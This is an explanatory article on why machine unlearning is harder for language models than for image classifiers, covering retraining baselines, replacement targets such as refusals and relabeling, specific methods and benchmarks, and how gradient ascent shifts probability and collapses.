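# Why it is harder to make a language model forget than an image classifier

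## What does it mean for a model to forget, and what do the two kinds of model output?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning research that tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The first motive was privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, and researchers asked what this should mean for a company that has trained a model on those data. A company can easily delete a row from a database but, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out, nobody can cleanly locate a single training example among a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024) lists other things that people may now want to remove from a model, including copyrighted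 material, outdated knowledge, toxic content and dangerous capabilities.

Researchers developed methods for making models forget largely on image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a short list ("cat", "truck"). Language models produce text, and many researchers think it is harder to make them forget. A common explanation is that a language model can produce so many different outputs. To judge that explanation, we need a few definitions and a description of what each kind of model computes.

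### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set $D_f$ is the part of the training set $D$ whose influence someone wants to remove. The retain set $D_r$ is the rest of $D$, and the model should behave as before on it. The retrained model is the result of running the same training procedure from scratch on $D_r$ alone, so nothing in it can derive from the forget set.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) built a strict definition on this idea in *Machine Unlearning*. Training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end in different parameters. A difference between two models therefore doesn't prove that their training data differed, so the definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning succeeds if training on a dataset and then unlearning some examples yields the same distribution of models as training without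 those examples.

Exact unlearning meets that definition. Full retraining is the obvious way to do it, and Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster one called SISA. They split the training set into shards, train one model on each shard and combine the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. To delete an example, they retrain only the model whose shard held it. On a simple dataset of purchases, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points (counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the top five), although starting from an already trained network made this drop considerably smaller.

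Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and changes it until it behaves, as nearly as possible, like the retrained one. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the task for language models as a minimisation. If $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of distributions that a given method can reach, the method should find

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

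where $D$ here stands for some measure of distance between distributions. Most methods in use are approximate, and most carry no proof. Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, is the simplest.

With small models, researchers can check an approximate method against the strict definition. Liu describes a 2023 competition in which entrants received a small image network and a set of face photographs marked as forget or retain examples. Each entry had to produce 512 unlearned models, which the organisers compared with 512 retrained models they had kept secret. Nobody can do this with a large language model, because even one retraining run is usually infeasible. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for these models. The survey's simpler goal is for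 the model to stop memorising content from the forget set and keep everything else. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) still uses the retrained model as the standard, and defines success on each prompt as giving every answer the probability that the retrained model would give it.

A model retrained without particular data may still produce the content somebody wanted gone. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who drops every copyrighted Spiderman image from the training data. The resulting model could still draw something very like him, since generative models generalise beyond their training examples. The paper therefore separates removal, which takes away the influence of particular data on the parameters, from suppression, which keeps particular content out of the outputs. Much of the work on language models pursues suppression but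 calls it unlearning.

### Forgetting an example, a class or a fact

Requests to forget also differ in what the model should forget. For classifiers, *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes random-subset forgetting, where the forget set is an arbitrary handful of examples from any classes, from class-wise forgetting, where it contains every example of one or more classes. Success looks different in the two cases. Suppose the forget set holds fifty of five thousand cat photographs. The retrained model has still learned about cats from the other 4,950 and will probably label most of the fifty correctly, so wrong labels on them would be a sign that the unlearning had gone too far. If the forget set holds all the trucks, the retrained model has no examples of that label to learn from and will label every truck as something else.

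Class-wise forgetting also tends to be the easier of the two. *CoUn* (2025) found that, when removing the class "truck", just continuing to train a classifier on the remaining data brought it close to the retrained model. The paper's explanation is that the forget set and the retain set overlap less when a whole class is removed.

The simplest request is for a language model to forget particular texts, such as a news article, a paragraph with someone's address, or a question with its answer. Qiu and colleagues call this sample-level unlearning. A growing number of papers attempt to remove all knowledge about an entity, such as a person or a book. Researchers usually reduce this larger request to sample-level unlearning by collecting or generating texts about the entity and using them as the forget set.

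That conversion hides a difficulty that class-wise forgetting does not have. The label column in an image dataset identifies every truck, but no column identifies every text that contains a given fact. Liu's example, "Biden is the US president", appears in news stories, books, casual messages and Liu's own article. He also asks whether forgetting Joe Biden should entail forgetting the colour of Biden's cat. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning*, add that many different questions and phrasings can draw out the same knowledge, so a test with one question is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. Some of this difficulty comes from the training texts and the prompts, and would remain even if the model could answer only "yes" or "no".

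### One choice, or many in a row

A classifier with $K$ labels takes an image $x$ and computes $K$ raw scores, called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

With the labels cat, dog and truck and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Training compares these probabilities with the correct label $y$ using the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.14 (in natural logarithms), and if it shows a truck, the loss is 4.14. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

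A language model ends in the same softmax, but its options are tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary $V$ is the fixed list of tokens it can choose from. One pass through the network gives one probability for each token in the vocabulary, for the next position only. To write a text, the system picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, a procedure called autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $q$ follows from the chain rule of probability. In the notation of Cong and colleagues,

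$$p(y \mid q) = p(y_1 \mid q) \times p(y_2 \mid q, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid q, y_{<T}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$.

Suppose someone asks a model where a novelist was born, and the answer "In Lima." consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. If unlearning cuts the second factor to 0.0008, the probability of the answer falls a thousandfold, although the probabilities of "In" and the full stop don't change. The answer "She comes from Lima" is a different sequence with its own product of factors. Its probability may fall too, because the two answers share the model's parameters, but the formula doesn't require it to.

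The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the cross-entropy loss for a text is the classifier's loss added up over positions:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}).$$

The $y_{<t}$ in this formula are the tokens of the reference text. When the loss is computed at position 12, the model receives the eleven correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. This method is called teacher forcing. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used it to measure the predictability of English, feeding models real text and recording the probability they gave to each actual next token. In unlearning, a forget sequence of twenty tokens directly trains the model at only twenty contexts, which are the beginnings of that one text. The model's outputs at all other contexts, including the beginnings of every paraphrase, change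 only through parameters shared with those twenty. A classifier's loss, by contrast, involves every output the model can give for an image, because all $K$ of them are in one softmax.

### How many outputs, and how many that matter

The difference in number is easy to work out. A common kind of test classifier has ten labels and so ten possible answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The number of texts exactly twenty tokens long is then

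$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{102}.$$

The number of possible texts depends far more on their length than on vocabulary size, which differs between model families. The table of models in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) gives 248,044 for the more recent Qwen 3.6. With twenty tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible texts for Llama 2 and $10^{108}$ for Qwen 3.6. With forty tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary, there are about $10^{204}$.

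Almost all of these texts are gibberish, though, and a trained model gives them almost no probability, so the raw count proves very little by itself. We can roughly estimate how many are sensible. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes how the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. From their guesses he estimated that each further letter of a long passage carries between 0.6 and 1.0 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice with equally likely answers. The Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English, so twenty tokens cover about 79 characters and carry about 47 to 79 bits. That corresponds to between $10^{14}$ and $10^{24}$ plausible texts, which is still far more than ten but smaller than the raw count by a factor of at least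 $10^{78}$.

By the same figures, one token carries about 2.4 to 3.9 bits, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among roughly 5 to 15 options. One step of a language model therefore has about as many realistic options as a ten-label classifier, and most of the language model's larger range of outputs comes from taking twenty such steps in a row. These figures are rough averages. The first words of a text are harder to guess than later ones, and Scheibner and colleagues found that with a long context a growing share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. They also found that in some kinds of text the information per character keeps falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, so Shannon's range may be too high for long documents. A specific question narrows the options further. The sensible answers to "Where was she born?" are a list of places, each with a modest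 number of phrasings.

The implausible texts are still somewhat relevant, because a model may no longer avoid them after unlearning. In one experiment in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), about a thousand batches of gradient ascent made a model answer harmful prompts with only whitespace.

### The claim of 2023

In the same paper, Yao and colleagues gave an early and explicit statement of three reasons why unlearning should be harder for language models than for classifiers. First, a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a classifier has labels. They wrote that unlearning is fairly clearly defined for a classifier, because one can check whether the samples fall into certain classes, whereas behaviours expressed in natural language are "much more ill-defined". Second, language models are too large for any method that requires heavy computation. Third,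 the training corpus is massive and often inaccessible, and retraining the model to obtain a ground truth is infeasible, so even evaluation is difficult.

These arguments come from the paper's introduction and still need to be tested. Only the first is about outputs. Cost and missing data would be problems for any sufficiently large model, including an image classifier trained on billions of private photographs. The first reason combines the number of possible outputs with the vagueness of success, which need not go together. The description of classification as clear-cut fits forgetting a whole class well but fits forgetting single examples poorly, because a model retrained without those examples may well still label them correctly. For language models, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains the vagueness more concretely, arguing that a generative model has no single correct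 answer because the same thing can be described in several ways.

Yao and colleagues also changed the goal. They wanted the model's output on an undesirable prompt to differ as much as possible from the undesirable answer, and they said that this departs from the traditional aim of matching the retrained model. They counted unrelated or nonsensical strings as success. The bad examples did not have to come from the training data and could instead represent a general concept such as harmfulness. This target is easier than the classifier's because nearly any other output will do, but it is also harder because the effect has to carry over to similar prompts that the training did not include, while behaviour on normal prompts stays close to the original. Whether it is harder to make language models forget therefore depends partly on the goal, and a fair comparison would keep the goal, the model's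 size and access to the data fixed while varying the type of output.

Two benchmarks have made such comparisons more practical by using data that the experimenters control. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a language model further on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, and a second copy trained only on the remaining authors serves as the retrained model.

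*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real texts: BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. For the news, the forget and retain sets are separate groups of articles. For the books, the forget set is the novels and the retain set is material from a fan encyclopaedia about them. Each set comes both as original text and as questions and answers drawn from it, so researchers can test separately whether a model still reproduces a passage and whether it can still answer questions about its content.

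## What should a model say in place of the forgotten answer?

Ordinary training aims to make the correct answer more likely, but a request to forget an answer leaves open what the model should give instead. Gradient ascent only makes the old answer unlikely, without specifying a replacement. Other methods train the model towards a replacement target, which can be a label, a text or a probability distribution. For a classifier, any other label on its list can be the target. People who work on language models have had to devise their own targets, and they disagree about what makes a good one.

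### Spare labels

Someone who wants a classifier to stop calling a picture a cat can train it towards a random other label, towards the label it rated second, or towards all the other labels at once. Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, took the last course. To delete an image $x$ with label $c$ from a classifier with $K$ labels, they make $K-1$ copies of the image, give each copy a different wrong label and train on all the copies in one batch. The combined loss is

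$$-\sum_{k \neq c} \log p(k \mid x),$$

which is smallest when every wrong label has probability $1/(K-1)$ and the old label has none. With ten labels, each deletion costs nine training examples and steers the model towards a probability of 1/9 for each wrong label. Retraining has to go through the whole remaining dataset at least once.

Li and Ghosh tried this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on new images was still 99.02% after 100 deletions. After 600 it was 96.99%, compared with 99.14% for the retrained model. The classifier still labelled 97.67% of the 600 deleted images correctly, so it had hardly learned the wrong labels. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the retrained model got 99.00% of the same images right without having seen them. But it means that these accuracies reveal little about whether the images' influence had gone. Li and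 Ghosh called the effect self-explanatory and reported no other test of it.

An even spread over the wrong labels also ignores what the classifier has learned about which of them are more plausible. The earlier picture had probabilities of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for truck. If "cat" is ruled out, dog is the better second guess, but random relabeling trains the model towards dog and truck equally. Goel and Sridhar (2025), in *Delete and Retain*, object that this upsets the model's ordering of the remaining classes, so they use the next-best class instead. They removed whole classes from models that sort documents into 4, 14 or 20 topics. Accuracy on the remaining classes was between 83% and 88% after random relabeling, and between 93% and 98% with their method, which was within one percentage point of the retrained model.

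Their method also adjusts the parameters using an estimate of the deleted class's influence, so the difference can't be credited entirely to the next-best label. More directly, their model and the retrained model chose the same label for 88% to 90% of the documents in the deleted class. When a whole class is deleted, the old model's second choice is therefore a fairly good guess at what the retrained model would answer, and it takes little compute to find. These classifiers read text but answer with a topic, so the available targets depend on the list of labels, not on the kind of data.

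### Why a random token won't do

If we apply random relabeling literally to one position of a text, with the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3, we need 127,999 copies of the example, one for each wrong token. A twenty-token answer needs about 2.6 million. We can instead use a single target distribution that assigns 1/127,999 to each wrong token, which pushes the model in exactly the same direction as all the copies. But the size of the vocabulary still makes this target useless. By the rough estimate in the previous section, only about 5 to 15 tokens are realistic at a typical position, so a token drawn at random from the vocabulary fits about once in ten thousand draws. "Truck" is the wrong label for a cat but still a well-formed answer, unlike "She was born in carburettor".

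Equal probabilities across all classes are a reasonable way for a classifier to express ignorance, but a flat distribution over all tokens is a poor target for a language model. A model that was never trained on text about a certain novelist should spread its probability across many cities when predicting where she was born, but it should still predict the grammar around the city's name with confidence. The target therefore has to be flatter at the few tokens that depend on the forgotten fact and stay sharp elsewhere.

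Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran into this difference within a single study, *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*. They had 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models forget several batches of data in succession. In two of their tasks, answering school science questions and sorting users' requests by intent, the model chose from a list of options, so they replaced the correct answer with a random option. They could not do this for TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, because the model answers in free text. Instead, they wrote 34 polite refusals and assigned them to the questions at random. The models and the training method were nearly the same in all three tasks, so TOFU lacked a ready-made target because of the form of the answer, not the size of the model.

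The lack of a ready-made target did not make forgetting less effective in that study. After three rounds, accuracy had fallen from 85% to 16% on the forgotten TOFU questions and from 100% to 41% on the forgotten intents. These results don't show that refusals work better than random labels, because the two accuracies measure different things. For TOFU, accuracy measures whether the reply is closer in meaning to the true answer than to some false ones. Still, the results show that a language model can learn a replacement once somebody has chosen one.

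### Gibberish and refusals

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the possible replacements differ by comparing several models' answers when asked for the birth date of Rajeev Majumdar, a TOFU author. The correct answer is June 9, 1951. A model trained with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set repeated one Cyrillic token about sixty times. A model trained to prefer refusals replied that it couldn't provide the information. The model trained with the paper's own method gave March 25, 1951. The retrained model, which had never seen anything about Majumdar, gave August 12, 1971.

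Researchers disagree about whether gibberish counts as success. Yao and colleagues accepted nonsensical strings as a good response to a harmful prompt. Gao and colleagues found that several earlier methods made a model repeat "answer" or "photo" endlessly, and classed this as failed unlearning. Both judgements make sense. Gibberish is harmless if the only aim is to block a dangerous reply, but it doesn't help somebody with an innocent question, and it makes the deletion obvious.

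A refusal is the closest thing a language model has to a spare label, because one fixed sentence fits almost any question. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains the model to answer "No idea" and finds that "Don't know that" gives equally complete forgetting. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) instead draws from a pool of 100 refusals so that the model does not overfit to one phrase, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) adds refusals worded to suit the question. Reasoning models need a longer target because they write out their working before they answer. *R-TOFU* (2025) therefore uses GPT-4o to write whole chains of reasoning that express hesitation, run into gaps and stop without an answer.

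The main risk with refusals is that the model will also refuse questions it should still answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* measured this with 400 questions on subjects close to the forgotten ones, each in ten wordings. The model refused in 3.4% of its replies and repeated fragments of a refusal in another 0.8%. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

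Refusals work badly for some kinds of output, such as a half-finished program or story, where the reader needs a continuation. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tried four existing methods on a model that writes programs. Two of the methods train the model towards template replies such as "I don't know". The four methods reached about 90% on a measure of forgetting but cut the model's general coding ability by more than 60%. Some of the resulting models refused to write code at all, and others produced endless line breaks or programs with broken syntax.

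### Estimating what an untrained model would say

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget the Harry Potter novels. For each position in the books, they needed the token that a model never trained on the novels would have predicted. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

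For one estimate, they trained the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model made Harry Potter associations even more readily than the original, so a token whose logit rose during the extra training probably had something to do with the books. They lowered the logits of those tokens with the formula

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}),$$

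where $v$ is the list of logits for all tokens, $\alpha$ is 5, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero so that falling logits have no effect. Suppose that after "Harry went back to class, where he saw" the original model has a logit of 10 for "Ron" and 6 for "Tom", and the reinforced model has 12 and 5. "Ron" drops to $10 - 5 \times 2 = 0$, "Tom" stays at 6, and "Tom" becomes the generic prediction. The formula does little where the original model was already almost certain of "Ron", because extra training can then hardly raise the logit.

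The other estimate relies on substitution. GPT-4 went through passages of the books, listed names and expressions peculiar to them, and suggested a neutral alternative for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. Eldan and Russinovich put the alternatives into the text and recorded what the original model predicted next. After "Harry Potter studies", the model's most likely next token was "magic", but after an unknown person's name it would predict something more like "art". That prediction serves as the label for the original sentence. When a name occurs twice, this method can train the model to contradict itself. In "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the label for the second "Harry" would be "Jon". They therefore left repeated terms out of the loss after their first appearance, and made the substitutes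 for those terms less likely.

To combine the two, they started from the predictions on the altered text, subtracted the reinforced model's excess and took the top token at each position as its new label. In one passage, the label for "Ron" became "her" and the label for "wands" became "gaze". They then trained the original model on the original text with the new labels for about 150 steps, which took about one GPU-hour. Meta had used 184,000 GPU-hours to train the model.

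The retrained model answered fluently. Asked who Harry Potter is, it described a British actor, writer and director, and it said his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. A familiarity score, based on 300 prompts that invited the model to reveal knowledge of the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general tests dropped slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Combining the two estimates worked better than using either alone. The reinforced model alone reduced familiarity only modestly. Substitution alone could reduce it as far as the combination did, but it harmed general performance more.

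The model retained some knowledge of the books. It still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, although it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series, and it could still supply the wizards' insult "Mudblood". The low familiarity score shows that the model rarely revealed knowledge of the books, but Eldan and Russinovich had no retrained Llama 2 with which to check whether its new answers were the ones a retrained model would give. They acknowledge that the novels are a convenient case, since their invented names are easy to find and replace. A textbook contains few such terms, and a dictionary of substitutes can't capture the ideas it conveys.

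### Editing the distribution, rewriting the answer

Later methods take the alternatives from the model's own probabilities and need no dictionary. Jiang and colleagues propose one for code, called PROD. At each position of the forgotten program, it sets the probability of the actual token to zero, keeps only the most likely tokens that make up 80% of the remaining probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The model then trains towards this distribution. Jiang and colleagues keep the target fixed from the start, because when it changed along with the model, the output tended to collapse into the most frequent token. Among the five methods they compared, PROD had the best balance of forgetting and coding ability on all three of their tasks.

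SHRED, the method of Hu and colleagues, changes the target only for some tokens, by default the half that the model found hardest to predict. For the rest, the target is the model's original distribution, which helps preserve its grammar and general knowledge without a retain set. Suppose that after "She was born in" the model gives 0.5 to Lima, 0.3 to Quito and 0.2 to Cusco. SHRED deletes Lima and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. This applies the classifier's next-best-label method to one token at a time and keeps the order of the remaining options. In a text, however, the runner-up may reveal the same fact, so a second version deletes all the leading candidates that together hold 90% of the probability.

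On the news articles of the MUSE benchmark, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell from 0.584 to 0.202, very close to the retrained model's 0.208. In the process, the model also lost knowledge it should have kept. Its score on questions about the retained articles fell from 0.552 to 0.389, while the retrained model scored 0.550. On TOFU, Hu and colleagues also trained the unlearned models briefly on 40 of the forgotten examples to see how much would come back. The average probability of the correct answers rose by 0.15 for SHRED and by 0.47 for negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent whose updates shrink once a text has become unlikely. It rose by 0.05 for the retrained model, which had nothing to recover, so SHRED had probably removed more than NPO but not everything.

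*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the whole answer. Another language model produces several versions of each forgotten question, including noisy ones and ones that approach the fact from a different angle, and writes a vague answer to each. For example, an answer that gave a person's email address is replaced with a statement that fans can use "conventional electronic communication channels". A language model then checks that the new answers don't introduce new private details. The final training set also contains sentence fragments to complete, unrelated everyday questions and the retain set, and the model is trained on it in the ordinary way.

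Xu and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of invented personal information. They counted an answer as forgotten if the model's reply contained few of its key names and details or contradicted it. GPT-4o graded the replies to forgotten questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance. In this test, gradient ascent and NPO also used the retain set for training.

| Method | Forgotten | Retained | Fluency | Relevance |
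|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.10 |

Gradient ascent has a perfect score for forgetting but gives unreadable replies, so the first column is misleading by itself. ReLearn forgot somewhat less but left a usable model. Three human judges reached a similar verdict, giving ReLearn 4.30 out of 5 for forgetting and 4.72 for relevance, against 4.94 and 1.04 for gradient ascent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ReLearn's training data included everyday questions and rewritten variants that the other methods lacked. Another version of NPO, which protects the retain set differently, was nearly as fluent as ReLearn (4.65), though it forgot less and scored only 0.35 for retention. Still, a positive target clearly helped the model keep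 writing sensible sentences.

### Is a fluent false answer better than none?

Hu and colleagues see an invented birth date as the right outcome, because the retrained model also produces an invented one. On this view, forgetting means undoing the effect of the data, so the correct answer is whatever the retrained model would have given, even if it is false. A refusal can be a fault, since it may reveal the deletion. If a model gives a date of birth for every author except one, anyone can guess which author asked to be forgotten.

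*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that an unlearned model should be honest, which means recognising what it doesn't know and consistently saying so. The paper counts invented answers, inconsistent replies and strings of rare tokens as failures. Its method, ReVa, adjusts an already unlearned model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with refusals. Here forgetting is meant to serve the people who will read the answers, and a confident wrong date misleads them. This harm is easy to overlook in TOFU because the authors in its dataset are fictional. With a real person, an invented date of birth keeps the true date private but spreads false information about them.

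Some of the measures in use don't score one kind of replacement answer above another. Xu and colleagues train models to give vague answers so as to avoid false statements, but their forgetting score gives full credit to a reply that contradicts the truth. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) instructs one automatic judge to flag gibberish but to pass both refusals and wrong answers, as long as they are coherent.

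Refusals aren't always truthful either. Gao and colleagues and *Distinguishable Deletion* both include the refusal "That hasn't been included in my training data." This is false for anything in the forget set, at least of the original training data. "I don't know" is safer, but it is also false if the model still has the knowledge and has only learned to withhold it.

How far the two views conflict depends on what the retrained model would do. On TOFU it invents dates, but its training on the benchmark consisted entirely of confident answers about made-up authors. Hu and colleagues report that this training made both the original and the retrained model invent answers to real-world questions, such as who wrote the novel *Train to Pakistan*. If a developer had taught the model to admit ignorance, the retrained version would probably decline to give Majumdar's birth date, so an honest reply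 would also match the retrained model's. The conflict remains for models that habitually guess, and for stories and programs, where a refusal is no use. It rarely arises with classifiers, because without a "don't know" label both the unlearned classifier and the retrained one have to call a truck something.

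## Where does the probability go when a token is made unlikely?

When gradient ascent makes an answer less likely, some other outputs must become more likely, because the probabilities sum to one. The formula for a single training step shows which ones, and it is the same for a classifier's labels and a language model's tokens.

### One step of gradient ascent

Let $y$ be the label or token that the training suppresses, and $p_y$ its current probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss $-\log p_y$, so it lowers $\log p_y$. By the definition of softmax,

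$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative with respect to $z_y$ is $1-p_y$, and with respect to any other logit $z_j$ it is $-p_j$. Moving the logits against this derivative, with a step size of $\eta$, gives

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta(1-p_y), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

The suppressed option's logit falls, and every other option's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. In practice, training changes the logits indirectly, by changing the network's parameters. The two formulas hold exactly, apart from a rescaling of $\eta$, when training adjusts only the last layer on a single input.

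Suppose that after "She was born in" a model gives 0.70 to Lima, 0.20 to Quito and 0.05 to Cusco, with the remaining 0.05 spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. We suppress Lima with $\eta = 1$. Adding $\delta$ to a logit $z$ multiplies $e^{z}$ by $e^{\delta}$, so before normalization Lima's probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.30} = 0.741$, Quito's by $e^{0.20} = 1.221$, Cusco's by $e^{0.05} = 1.051$, and the rest by almost exactly 1. The products are 0.519, 0.244, 0.053 and 0.050, which sum to 0.865. Dividing by that sum gives about 0.60 for Lima, 0.28 for Quito, 0.061 for Cusco and 0.058 for the rest.

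The step changes the other tokens' logits as well as Lima's. If it lowered only Lima's logit, the other tokens would share the probability Lima loses in proportion to what they already had, so their ratios would stay the same. With Lima at 0.60, Quito would then have 0.267, and Cusco and the rest would have 0.067 each. The actual probabilities differ little from these after one step, but the difference grows with further steps.

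| Steps | Lima | Quito | Cusco | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.93 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| 5, if ratios stayed the same | 0.017 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

After five steps, Quito has nearly all the probability, and Cusco is less likely than at the start, although the training did not target Cusco. A token's probability rises only if its factor is larger than the probability-weighted average factor. In the first step that average is 0.865, so even the rare tokens, with a factor of about 1, gain probability. As Quito's probability grows, its factor grows too, which raises the average. In the third step the average is 1.03, and the rare tokens begin to lose probability. In the fourth it is 1.39, and Cusco loses probability too. Quito gains at every step because it always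 has the largest factor.

### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect. Whatever the starting probabilities, the suppressed option becomes less likely and the most likely of the other options becomes more likely. The effect on the remaining options depends on the distribution, but likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, especially if the model was already confident. Ren's intuitive explanation is that a softmax probability shrinks if its own logit falls or the sum in the denominator grows, and raising the largest logit increases that sum the most because the exponential function is steepest there.

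The effect is stronger when the suppressed token was already unlikely. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to one token, 0.20 to a second and 0.001 to the token we suppress, with the remaining 0.099 spread thinly over many others. One step with $\eta = 1$ takes less than 0.001 from the suppressed token, but the first token rises to 0.80, the second falls to 0.14 and the rest together fall to 0.056. The first token gains over a hundred times more probability than the suppressed token loses. This situation is common in unlearning, because a forget sequence soon becomes unlikely and training continues.

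Ren demonstrates the same effect on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, so it isn't specific to language. The difference is in what the runner-up means. If a classifier has to forget the class "cat", the runner-up for a picture of a cat is by definition another label, so even a classifier that puts all its probability on "dog" has stopped calling the picture a cat. Goel and Sridhar's results suggest that the retrained model would often choose the runner-up too. If the forget set is only a handful of cat pictures, squeezing can go too far, but it doesn't bring the old label back.

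The most likely alternative to a suppressed token may begin a sentence that expresses the same fact. If training suppresses the answer "She was born in Lima", the probability lost by "She" may go to "The", which can begin "The novelist comes from Lima". The training suppressed "Lima" only after "She was born in", so "Lima" may remain nearly as likely after "The novelist comes from".

This problem arises because many different sequences give the same answer. The size of the vocabulary contributes little, since squeezing moves probability mostly to one or a few tokens at each position, whether there are ten options or 128,000. A language model that had to reply with a single letter from A to D would therefore behave like a classifier in this respect. A classifier with two nearly synonymous labels would have some of the same difficulty as a language model.

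### Why gradient ascent doesn't stop

Ordinary training slows down by itself because each step raises the correct option's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$, which approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches one. Gradient ascent lowers the logit by the same formula, but now $p_y$ approaches zero, so the step grows towards $\eta$ and the loss rises without limit. In the example above, once Quito has nearly all the probability, each step lowers Lima's logit by about 1 and raises Quito's by about 1. Lima's probability then keeps falling by a factor of about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ per step.

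Zhang, Lin and colleagues make this argument in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), using a simple $K$-class classifier. On an example the classifier has already forgotten, the gradient keeps a constant size, so the distance the parameters move can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Lowering a probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ hardly matters to anyone reading the outputs, but it requires the parameters to keep moving, and the model uses those parameters for everything else.

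Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, its general performance soon dropped to zero. Its similarity to the retrained model on questions about those authors improved briefly and then fell. Continuing gradient ascent can therefore undo its early progress, and the loss doesn't indicate when to stop.

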